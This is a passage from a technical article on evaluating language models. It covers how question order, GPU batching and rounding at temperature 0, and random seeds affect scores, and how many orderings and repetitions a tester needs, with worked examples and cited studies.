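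No published study seems to have tested whether shuffling a set of separate right-or-wrong questions within one conversation changes a text model's total score. This is surprising, since people often test models by typing questions into a single chat. A review of cancer research, *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, found that only 9 of 34 studies opened a new chat for each prompt. Carry-over could have affected many of the others, but it can't be detected from their scores alone.

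### The 20 questions in a conversation

Without a measured figure, the tester can use an invented one to work out what a modest effect would look like. Suppose the model now answers the 20 questions in one conversation, and each mistake already in the context lowers its chance of success on each later coin-flip question by 2 percentage points. The six questions it always gets right and the six it always gets wrong are unaffected.

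If the six hopeless questions come first, the model starts the coin-flip questions with a success probability of 0.50 − 6 × 0.02 = 0.38, and further mistakes lower that probability.

- Sure questions first, then coin flips, then hopeless ones: 9.7 correct answers expected, or 48.5%.
- Hopeless questions first, then coin flips, then sure ones: 8.7 expected, or 43.4%.
- Average over all orderings: 9.2 expected, or 46.0%.

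The expected number of correct answers differs by about one between the two sorted orders, but by much less between random orderings. Each hopeless question lowers that number by about 0.021 for every coin-flip question that comes after it. Adding up the coin-flip questions that come after each of the six hopeless ones gives an average of 24 in a random ordering, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The expected number of correct answers therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.17, or about 0.8 percentage points of the score.

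That corresponds to an order variance of roughly 0.00007, compared with about 0.005 from sampling. A tester who shuffled the questions in the conversation before each run would see scores vary by about 7 points, almost entirely because of sampling. The average score would be 4 points below the 50% expected from separate calls.

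## Why do answers vary even when each question is asked alone?

Even when each question is sent in a separate call, the answers can change from run to run. Random sampling usually causes most of the change. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic also causes some, even at temperature 0, and its effect can depend on the other requests the computer is handling.

### How one token changes a solution

Because each token influences the ones after it, an early choice can decide the whole solution. Suppose a word problem calls for addition, and the model starts its working with "Add" 60% of the time and with "Multiply" 40% of the time. It gets the right answer in 90% of the replies that start with "Add" and in 5% of those that start with "Multiply".

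- Success probability: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.
- Variance of the mark: 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246.
- Part of that variance due to the first word: 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.05)² = 0.173, or 70%.

The reply may run to hundreds of tokens, but one of them accounts for most of the uncertainty about the mark.

In long reasoning, the most likely next tokens often have similar probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer setup, the same question produced 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". This shift would make little difference at temperature 1, because either word could come up anyway, but at temperature 0 the first setup always continues with "know" and the second with "have".

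In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after such a switch. They ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the first 512 tokens of each pair of replies. The two replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. After that, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

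### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same output

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Many people run models in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
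- Starting with 1: 1 + 0.0016 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

With FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result in this example.

A model computes each token from a huge number of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The fastest split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so a question may run with three others now and with 30 an hour later. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the rounding.

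Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that servers give different answers to the same prompt mainly because their load varies. Willison (2025) quotes the argument, which applies to ordinary processors as well as GPUs. *GYROval* (2026) recounts the company's experiment, in which a large open model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and eight another. When the company replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

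The size and shape of the batch can affect a request's result, but the content of the other requests has no direct effect. Gond and colleagues explain that the sums for one request don't include numbers from the others, and that most kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size.

### How much scores change at temperature 0

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). On some tasks, the best and worst runs scored up to 15 points apart.

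Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered 96% of the questions on a navigation task the same way in all ten runs, but only 22% of those on a college mathematics task. In mathematics, it got 46 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Its median mathematics score was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so unreadable answers may account for some of the variation.

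Atil and colleagues used hosted services for these tests and could only guess why the answers varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. This suggests that the variation comes from how servers handle requests rather than from the model.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 setups that they controlled. The setups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most, and its BF16 scores on the 30 competition problems of AIME24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. With 12 scores, that implies a gap of at least 17 points between the best and worst, although people sometimes quote the standard deviation as the full spread.

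That is as much variation as 30 independent coin tosses would produce, since √(0.25/30) is 9.1 points. An estimate from 12 setups is uncertain by about a fifth, so the true figure may be lower. Still, temperature 0 clearly didn't make this model's score stable. The two models that answer without long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies differed between setups for more than 90% of the 500 problems in MATH500, but its score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Many of the differing replies must have received the same mark, and gains and losses on the others largely cancelled out. When the model ran in FP32, replies differed for only 2.2% of the problems, and the AIME24 score didn't change.

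Answers to short tasks can vary much less. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), 1% to 7% of outputs at temperature 0 differed as text, but fewer than 1% differed in meaning.

Model size seems to have little effect on the rounding noise itself. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) batched general-knowledge questions with other questions and recorded the token probabilities over 50 runs. The noise was similar in four versions of Gemma 3, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In every model they tested, the noise mattered mainly for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

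A small change in the raw scores moves a probability near 0.5 much more than a probability near 0 or 1, as with the log-odds shifts in Armstrong's study. Rounding is more likely to change the answer when a model often assigns similar probabilities to its top tokens or writes long replies.

Fu and colleagues found that the noise grew as batches went from 2 to 16 requests, but Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in their smaller batches. Together, these results don't support a simple rule that small batches are safer.

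Suppose the tester runs the 20-question test at temperature 0 on a busy server, and rounding effectively makes two of the answers coin tosses between right and wrong, while the other 18 never change. The standard deviation of the score is then √(2 × 0.25)/20, or 3.5 points, which is half the 7 points from sampling in the original test.

### When the order of separate requests matters

Changing the order of the list can change the answers even though no question can see another. This can happen in three ways.

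If the software sends questions in batches of eight, changing their order can change which ones are batched together. Prompts and replies differ in length, so the dimensions of the computation change as some requests finish before others.

Caches can have a similar effect. A server can store its calculations for the beginning of one prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. If all 20 prompts open with the same instructions, the server may do those calculations for the first and reuse them for the other 19. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM, a popular program for running models, and compared the raw token scores with and without a reused cache. The scores should have been identical, but they matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. A mismatch in the last digit need not change the answer, but it can when two tokens have nearly equal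 scores.

Finally, the questions may share a stream of random numbers. Suppose the software sets one seed at the start of the run and uses one random number for each sampled token. If the first reply has 50 tokens, the second reply starts with the 51st number. Moving a question, or adding one token to a reply, changes the numbers used for every later question.

This can look like an order effect. With a fixed seed and a steady local setup, a tester might get 55% every time the questions run in the original order and 45% every time they run in another. The difference would come entirely from different random draws. With many different seeds, both orders would average 50%.

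The tester can avoid a shared stream of random numbers by using a separate seed for each question and repetition, for example one derived from the question's label and the repetition number. A question then gets the same random numbers wherever it appears in the list. Qin and colleagues build on this idea in their definition of deterministic output, which requires the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler for each request.

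Using the same seed for every repetition of a question can produce ten copies of one answer, which don't measure how likely the model is to answer correctly. Using the same seed for different questions can also make their results correlated. In the worst case, the model would get all eight coin-flip questions right or all eight wrong, so the score would be either 70% or 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 7.

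A seed also has no effect on the choice of tokens at temperature 0. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports three runs at that temperature with different seeds, but the seeds served only as labels, and the variation came from the hardware and the servers. Even at higher temperatures, fixing the seed may not make answers repeatable. As tairc points out in *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, Google Cloud describes the seed as a best-effort feature, not a guarantee.

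### Controlling the arithmetic

The simplest control for a short test on local hardware is to send one request at a time with caching turned off. This is slow on a busy server, but speed rarely matters for 20 questions. The tester should also keep the hardware and software version the same.

Batch-independent kernels allow larger batches without changing the order of the additions. vLLM offers a mode that uses them, as does SGLang, another program for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. These kernels can be slow. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, switching to the deterministic mode cut speed from 931 to 415 tokens a second. *GYROval* reports a smaller penalty of roughly 33% for deterministic settings.

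These modes don't work equally well for every model. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-independent mode produced identical scores for Llama-3.1-8B in all their comparisons. For the smaller Gemma3-4B, one version of that mode produced identical scores in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the software split a long prompt into different pieces. Their own program, Vosti, produced identical scores in every comparison for both models.

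Other researchers have looked for solutions with less overhead. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in batches of fixed shape and goes back if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a standard shape, so the kernels add numbers in the same order without having to be redesigned. Neither method ensures that different types of GPU produce the same results. The ReproFuse kernels in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) do, because they use only operations that follow a common standard.

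Higher precision reduces the rounding error, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between setups.

Identical output is useful for checking a result or finding a bug, but someone who wants to know how often a model succeeds needs several independent samples. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging sampled runs if there is enough computing power, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24, the average of 64 sampled runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across six setups.

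They also argue that sampling in BF16 takes more runs than in FP32, but the evidence is mixed. With 64 runs, that model's average varied more in FP32, by 0.74 points. Sampling alone could explain both figures, because with a within-question variance of 0.10, the average of 64 runs on 30 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.10/(30 × 64)), or 0.72 points.

### Ten repetitions of every question

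The most direct evidence on small models comes from Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Nine small models and three medium ones (50 to 80 billion parameters) answered MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question. Fourteen small models also answered the 1,273 questions of MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam and have five options each.

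The models had to give the letter of the answer first, and the software usually stopped the reply after three tokens, so long reasoning can't explain the variation. Pinhanez and colleagues count a question as consistent if the model picks the same option, right or wrong, at least nine times in ten. The table shows their results on MMLU-Redux for the three general small models and two of the medium ones.

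| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

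The third medium model, Mixtral-8x7B, was consistent on 99% of the questions at temperature 0.3, which gives the medium models a range of 96% to 99%. But the reported standard deviation of its scores between runs, 9 to 10 points, is implausible, because independent answers to even 1,000 questions can't produce more than 1.6. At temperature 0.7, the conference paper gives 10 points, while an extended version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), gives 0.1. One faulty run in ten might explain the large figures, since the other nine would still give matching answers.

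Two of IBM's Granite models, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, have identical MMLU-Redux results at all three temperatures. This is probably a copying error, because they scored 42.2% and 29.6% on MedQA at temperature 0.3. The table also gives Llama-3-8B-instruct an accuracy of 40.5% on MedQA at that temperature, but the model was consistently right on 50% of the questions, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 45%. The calculations below leave out all these rows.

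Consistency depends on more than model size. Llama-3-8B has as many parameters as its instruction-trained version, yet it was consistent on far fewer questions. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, consistency ranged from 49% to 96% among models trained on medical material, so specialist training doesn't guarantee stable answers. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models may have memorised more of the benchmark questions. The gap between the small and medium models is still very large. Fu and colleagues found that rounding noise is similar at all sizes, which suggests that the gap arises mainly because small models give competing answers similar probabilities.

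A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. At temperature 0.3, deepseek-llm-7b was consistently right on 41% of the MMLU-Redux questions and consistently wrong on 33%. Llama-3-8B's consistent answers were more reliable at higher temperatures, with 94% right at 1.0 compared with 81% at 0.3, even though its overall accuracy fell. At the higher temperature, only the answers it strongly favoured could still come up nine times in ten, and those were more often right.

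### What nine matching answers show

Pinhanez and colleagues treat a question that passes their test as one on which the model gives its usual answer 99% of the time. They chose the cut-off because a model that did so would almost always pass. But many less consistent answers pass too. If the commonest answer has a probability of 0.8, the chance that it comes up nine or ten times is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.376, or 38%.

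The same calculation for other probabilities shows how gradually the test separates them.

| Probability of the commonest answer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing "9 of 10" | 15% | 38% | 74% | 91% | 99.6% |

A question that the model answers the same way with probability 0.9 still passes about three times in four. The reported 53% to 79% therefore probably overstates how many questions the small models answer with 99% consistency. Ten repetitions are too few to reliably distinguish a probability of 0.9 from 0.99 on a single question.

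In the 20-question test, the 12 questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong will count as consistent if it repeats the same wrong answer to each question it gets wrong. If the model splits evenly between two answers on each of the other eight, each has only a 2% chance of counting as consistent, so about 61% of the test should be consistent. If the most common answer to each of those eight had a probability of 0.8 instead, three of them would be consistent on average and the figure would rise to 75%. The results of this invented test would be similar to those of the small models in the study.

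### Why the score barely moves on a long benchmark

Although the three general small models often changed their answers, their MMLU-Redux scores at temperature 0.3 had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. When thousands of answers vary independently, most gains and losses cancel. The variation in the number of correct answers grows only with the square root of the test's length, so the percentage score varies less on a longer test.

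MedQA is a clearer example because its exact size is known. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 28% of the 1,273 questions, or about 356. Yet its score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, or about ten questions.

On a test of 30 similar questions, the standard deviation would be larger by a factor of √(1,273/30), or about 6.5. That makes it 5.2 points, or about one and a half questions. For the other small models at that temperature, the standard deviation on MedQA ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 points, which would be about 1 to 8 points on 30 questions. A model whose score barely changes between runs of a large benchmark can therefore vary by several points between runs of a short test.

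A tester can also use the MedQA results to check the within-question variance of 0.10 assumed for the 20-question test. The within-question variance is the variance of a score multiplied by the number of questions. For Llama-3-8B, this is 0.008² × 1,273 = 0.08, which is close to the assumed value. Other small models in the study range from about 0.005 to 0.18, so it isn't safe to use one model's figure for another.

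A stable total can also hide a large gap between a model's average score and the share of questions it gets right every time. In a 2026 study that tairc describes, 16 models attempted 100 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The average success rate was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems that a model solved every time. In the 20-question test, the model averages 50% but would be expected to get only 31% of the questions right in all five runs, a gap of 19 points.

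## How can an order effect be told from random variation, and are six orderings enough?

A model whose questions share a prompt or a conversation might score 50% in one order and 40% in another. Its answers can also vary between runs of the same order, so those two scores are weak evidence of an order effect. The tester also needs to run the same ordering several times to measure this variation, because only a larger difference between orderings suggests that order affects the score.

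### Repeating the same ordering

Suppose the tester runs the 20-question test in six different orders and counts the questions that get a mix of right and wrong marks. Even if order has no effect, each of the eight coin-flip questions has a 1 − 2 × 0.5⁶, or 97%, chance of getting a mix, so about 39% of the test would seem to depend on order. Six runs in a single order would also give about 39%, so the tester could see that changing the order wasn't causing the mixed marks.

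*Same Evidence, Different Answer* includes a control of this kind in Facet-Probe, its audit of 18 models that accept both images and text. The researchers presented each item in six randomly chosen orderings and counted it as flipped if the six answers were not all the same. For the control, they sent the standard ordering six times and counted flips the same way. The difference between the two flip rates estimates how much instability comes from order. The table shows some results for two Gemini models at temperature 0.

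| Dataset | What changed places | Model | Flips in one ordering | Flips across six orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA | Images | Gemini Pro | 3% | 10% |
| MedFrameQA | Images | Gemini Flash | 10% | 14% |
| MedXpertQA | Retrieved passages | Gemini Pro | 11% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA | Retrieved passages | Gemini Flash | 15% | 21% |

Most of Flash's flips on MedFrameQA would probably have happened without reordering, but without the control a reader would attribute them all to order. The remaining 4 points could be chance, since the dataset has only 195 usable items. The control repeats only the standard ordering, so it would underestimate random variation in the shuffled orderings if answers were steadier in the standard one.

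Small models flipped much more often. When the answer options changed places, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5-VL flipped on 79% of items, the 9-billion version on 40% and the 27-billion version on 27%. These models had no control at temperature 0, but they ran on a local GPU and always took the most likely token. Noise between runs was therefore probably low, and order probably caused most of the flips.

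All of this concerns the order of options, passages, documents or images within one question. Facet-Probe's main results don't cover the order of the questions in a test, so a tester can use its method to study question order but can't apply its figures.

The flip count also works badly at higher temperatures. For answer options, the excess over the control fell from about 5 percentage points at temperature 0 to about 2 at higher temperatures, but order may have mattered just as much. A question might have a success probability of 0.6 in half of the orderings and 0.4 in the other half. Six runs in one ordering would then give mixed marks 95% of the time, and six runs, each in a random ordering, would do so 97% of the time. The excess is only 2 points because the marks are nearly always mixed even when the order is fixed.

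Comparing pairs of marks avoids this ceiling. Two runs of that question in the same ordering disagree with probability 0.48, and two runs in separately drawn orderings disagree with probability 0.50. The difference is always twice the variance of p_i across orderings. Here the variance is 0.01, so p_i has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The same kind of control works when many items share a prompt. *PRISM* (2026) had a judge model (one that grades other text) score 16 summaries in a single prompt, and measured how its scores responded to changes in the grading instructions. The correlation between these responses was 0.68 when the order was repeated and 0.32 when it changed. Order clearly mattered, but 0.32 should be compared with 0.68 rather than 1, because the responses varied even when the order stayed the same.

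### Running every order of the answer options

A question with four options has only 24 option orders, so a tester can run them all. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) presents inspect_permute, a tool that does this to measure position bias, the tendency to do better or worse depending on where the right option appears. Tamba ran four commercial models on five subjects from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, using 24,000 calls at temperature 0. That is enough to run 50 questions per subject in all 24 orders, with the right answer in each position in 300 calls for each model and subject.

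Many published measurements shuffle the options only once. Tamba points out that this mixes position bias with noise from the content and from sampling. Running every order removes the variation that comes from picking only some orders, but not the noise in each answer, so one call per order is still not a full control. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, Grok 4's score on a small dataset varied a lot when the options changed places, and the researchers had to run the same order again to judge how much of that was noise.

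Tamba could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes too few errors for the test to find a pattern, so a null result is not evidence that the model is unbiased. Inspect_permute reorders answer options, not questions, but the same problem applies to question order. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right in every run, shuffling them can hardly change its score, even though order might have a large effect on harder questions.

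### The variance of an average score

Nobody can run every order of 20 questions, so the tester has to take a sample. Suppose the tester draws K orderings at random and does R runs in each, on a fixed test of N questions. The average score then has two sources of error. The chosen orderings may be kinder or harsher than average, and this part shrinks as K grows. The sampling noise in the answers shrinks with the total number of runs, K × R. On the fixed-test reading, the variance of the average score is

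order variance ÷ K + within-question variance ÷ (N × K × R).

If the order standard deviation for the 20-question test is 4 points, close to the 4.4 points in the invented shared prompt, the order variance is 0.04² = 0.0016. The within-question variance stays at 0.10. The table shows four ways to use ten runs.

| Plan | Order part | Sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordering, 10 runs | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 4.6 points |
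| 2 orderings, 5 runs each | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 3.6 points |
| 5 orderings, 2 runs each | 0.00032 | 0.0005 | 2.9 points |
| 10 orderings, 1 run each | 0.00016 | 0.0005 | 2.6 points |

Ten runs in one ordering all share that ordering's effect on the score, so even a thousand would leave a standard error of 4 points in the estimated average over orderings. Using a new ordering for every run gives a more precise estimate.

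If the questions will always come in one order, as on a form that never changes, the tester should use that order for every run. Order then adds no variance to the score, and the standard error after ten runs is 2.2 points.

One run per ordering gives the best average, but it can't show how much of the variation comes from order. To find that out, the tester needs at least two runs in each of several orderings, and can then estimate

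order variance = variance of the ordering averages − (variance between runs in one ordering ÷ R).

The result can be negative, in which case there is no sign of an order effect. Alternating the orderings helps, because if each one is finished before the next starts, a change in the server halfway through could look like an order effect.

Two runs in each of six orderings are too few to detect the assumed order effect reliably. Sampling noise alone would give the ordering averages a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the order effect raises this only to 6.4. A standard test of whether the averages differ (an F test at the 5% level) would detect the effect about 13% of the time. With ten runs in each ordering, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points from noise alone and 4.6 with the order effect, and the test would detect the effect about 72% of the time. Those 60 runs would give the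 average score a standard error of 1.9 points, whereas 60 runs in 60 different orderings would reduce it to 1.0. The best plan therefore depends on whether the tester wants to detect an order effect or average it out.

### Why the whole run is the unit

The sampling part of the formula assumes that answers within a given ordering are independent. They aren't independent in a shared context, because a mistake on question 3 stays in the context and may affect question 4. If the marks on the eight coin-flip questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of their total rises from 2 to 8 × 0.25 × (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 4.8, and the standard deviation of a single run's score rises from 7 points to 11.

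A standard error that treats ten runs of 20 questions in a shared context as 200 independent answers can therefore be much too small. The tester should calculate one score per run, take the standard deviation of those scores and divide it by the square root of the number of runs. This accounts for the correlations between answers without measuring them. If several runs use the same ordering, the tester should average them first and treat each ordering's average as one observation.

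### What six orderings can do

Three questions have 3! = 6 possible orders, so six runs, one per order, cover them all. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) tried all six orders of three parts of a prompt, rather than of test questions, and found that its methods ranked the same way each time.

Ten questions have 3,628,800 orderings, but the precision of a random sample of orderings depends on how many the tester draws, much more than on what fraction of the total they make up. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Six orderings are a problem because six is a small sample, and it would be small even if there were far fewer orderings to draw from.

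In the 20-question test, a single run in a random ordering has a variance of 0.0016 + 0.005 = 0.0066, or a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The average of six such runs has a standard error of 8.1/√6 = 3.3 points. Because the tester has to estimate the spread from the same six scores, the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from the t distribution and is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore about plus or minus 8.5 points, or about 41% to 59% for an average of 50%.

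The next table gives typical intervals for other numbers of orderings, with one run per ordering. The last column shows how far the true standard deviation of the scores could be from the one the tester calculates.

| Orderings | 95% interval for the average | True spread ÷ estimated spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±20 points | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 6 | ±8.5 points | 0.62 to 2.45 |
| 10 | ±5.8 points | 0.69 to 1.83 |
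| 20 | ±3.8 points | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | ±2.3 points | 0.84 to 1.25 |

Six orderings give an even less accurate estimate of the spread than of the average. If six scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 5 to 20. Six scores are therefore too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 8.1 points, with an order effect, from one of 7.1 points without it, which the tester must do to detect the effect.

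People often report the gap between the best and worst orderings, which is even more misleading. With no order effect, the best and worst of six runs of the 20-question test differ by about 18 points on average, and the best and worst of 100 runs differ by about 33. Because the gap grows with the number of orderings, gaps from studies that tried different numbers aren't comparable. Quoting the best score from six orderings would overstate the model's performance by about 9 points, even with no order effect.

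Six orderings can also miss a change in an individual answer. A question that gets a different answer in one ordering out of ten has a 53% chance of getting the same answer in all six. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* therefore treats its flip rates as lower bounds. Three orderings found most, but not all, of the flips that six found. A check that compared only two answers found between 47% and 80% of them in text tasks.

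A tester could instead count how often each format scores higher. Suppose they run the test six times with all the questions in one prompt, each time in a fresh order, and pair each run with one that uses separate calls. If the shared prompt makes no difference, either run in a pair is equally likely to score higher, ignoring ties. The probability that all six differences favour the same format is then 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03, so that result would be reasonable evidence of a difference. The probability that at least five do is 0.22, so five out of six would be very little evidence.

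### When six are enough

Six runs are enough to detect a large effect that the tester has specified in advance. In the invented example of a shared prompt where the model never gets past the tenth question, the model averages 40% with easy questions first and 10% with hard questions first. Each run has a sampling standard deviation of 5 points, so three runs in each order would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 4 points, which is small compared with the 30-point gap.

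Six random orderings of the same prompt would almost certainly not include one as good as easy-first, because their expected scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points around 25% and easy-first is more than three standard deviations above that. Chen and colleagues handled this problem by testing six deliberate arrangements of their items alongside random shuffles. Models often did worse than in the random order when the items with the majority label came in the middle or at the end. A tester worried about a particular arrangement should test it directly instead of relying on a shuffle to produce it.

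Six orderings are also enough when the scores hardly vary. If a model gives short answers at temperature 0 and its scores over random orderings have a standard deviation of 2 points, six runs give an interval of plus or minus 2.1 points. Even plus or minus 8.5 points is precise enough for some purposes. A tester who needs a pass rate of at least 60% and sees an average of 35% doesn't need more runs.

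### Rotations and Williams designs

The orderings can follow a fixed rule instead of being random. Researchers who study answer options have several sets of orderings that need less computation, and the same ideas work for questions. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) lists the original order plus its reverse, the full set of rotations, and random subsets of the same sizes.

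Just two runs, one in the reverse order of the other, give every question the same average position. A question in position 3 of 20, for example, moves to position 18. In the shared prompt where the model stops after ten questions, it reaches each question in exactly one of the two orders, and the expected score averaged over both is exactly 25%. In a conversation, each question comes before every other question once and after it once. The method fails if the model does worst in the middle, because the middle questions stay in the middle in both runs.

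A Latin square is a set of orderings in which each question takes each position exactly once. Rotating the list gives the simplest one. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) notes that, for answer options, no smaller set has this property, and that averaging over a limited number of random orders removes the effect of order only in expectation. Ten questions need ten orderings, so six can't put every question in every position. Rotation also keeps the same questions next to each other in nearly every ordering.

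Williams designs solve the problem of neighbours. They are Latin squares in which each question also comes directly after every other question equally often. With an even number of questions, the number of orderings equals the number of questions. An odd number generally takes twice as many. For six questions, the six orderings are:

| Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
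| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The first row is 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. After the 1, it alternates between the lowest and highest numbers left. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row before, with 6 becoming 1. Each of the 30 ordered pairs of questions appears side by side exactly once. Run D is run A backwards, E is B backwards, and F is C backwards, so each question comes before every other question in half of the runs.

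Six orderings therefore suit six questions very well. They could also work for a longer test divided into six blocks, such as six topics, if the tester moves whole blocks and shuffles the questions inside them. The tester should assign the numbers 1 to 6 to the questions or blocks at random, so that any effect the design doesn't balance has no fixed direction. A Williams design controls what comes immediately before a question, but an answer may also depend on a particular combination of earlier questions.

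A full design for the 20-question test takes 20 runs. If it cancelled the order effect completely, the standard error would be 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for 20 random orderings. The gain is small because most of the remaining error is sampling noise, which no arrangement of the questions can cancel. Random orderings are simpler, and the ordinary formula for the standard error applies directly. Balancing the order helps more when sampling noise is low and order effects are strong.

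### Choosing the number of variants in advance

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a method for choosing how many versions of a prompt to test. The versions differ in ways that keep the meaning, such as the wording of the instruction or the order or labels of the answer options. They did not vary the order of the questions, but the calculation would be the same.

The tester first chooses an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest 1 percentage point and 10%. The tester then defines the set of allowed changes and runs one reference model on many variants (100 in their study). For each possible number of variants, n, the tester draws many subsets of that size and compares each subset's average score with the average over all 100. The tester picks the smallest n for which 95% of the subsets are within 1 point. Finally, the tester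 runs every model on n randomly chosen variants and reports the spread of the scores along with the average.

They tried this with five large models on three benchmarks. The variance in scores across variants ranged from almost zero to 0.0051, which is a standard deviation of about 7 points. The number of variants needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. The small model Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so it could be used to choose a cautious number for the larger model with less computation. But a number that is enough for a large model may be too low for a small one.

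The method can underestimate how many variants are needed when scores vary a lot, because it treats the average over the 100 variants as the truth, and a subset of 67 already contains two-thirds of them. With a variance of 0.0051, about 67 variants would seem to be enough, whereas the usual formula, (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ acceptable error)², gives 196. Lior and colleagues also apply the limit of 0.01 to the error in the variance, which hardly restricts it, since the largest variance they found was about half that limit.

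Small tests need a looser precision target. For the 20-question test, with its standard deviation of 8.1 points, the formula gives about 250 orderings to get within 1 point. Getting within 5 points takes 11, or 13 after allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is itself an estimate. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, followed the approach with up to ten reworded versions of each question, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model from 222 questions.

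Searching for the best order is a different task. *Order Matters* found that trying 64 to 128 orderings of the solved examples in a prompt was enough to get one that performed nearly as well as the best. It chose the ordering on a separate set of questions, which avoids the inflated score that comes from choosing and testing on the same questions.

### Has anyone measured it for whole tests?

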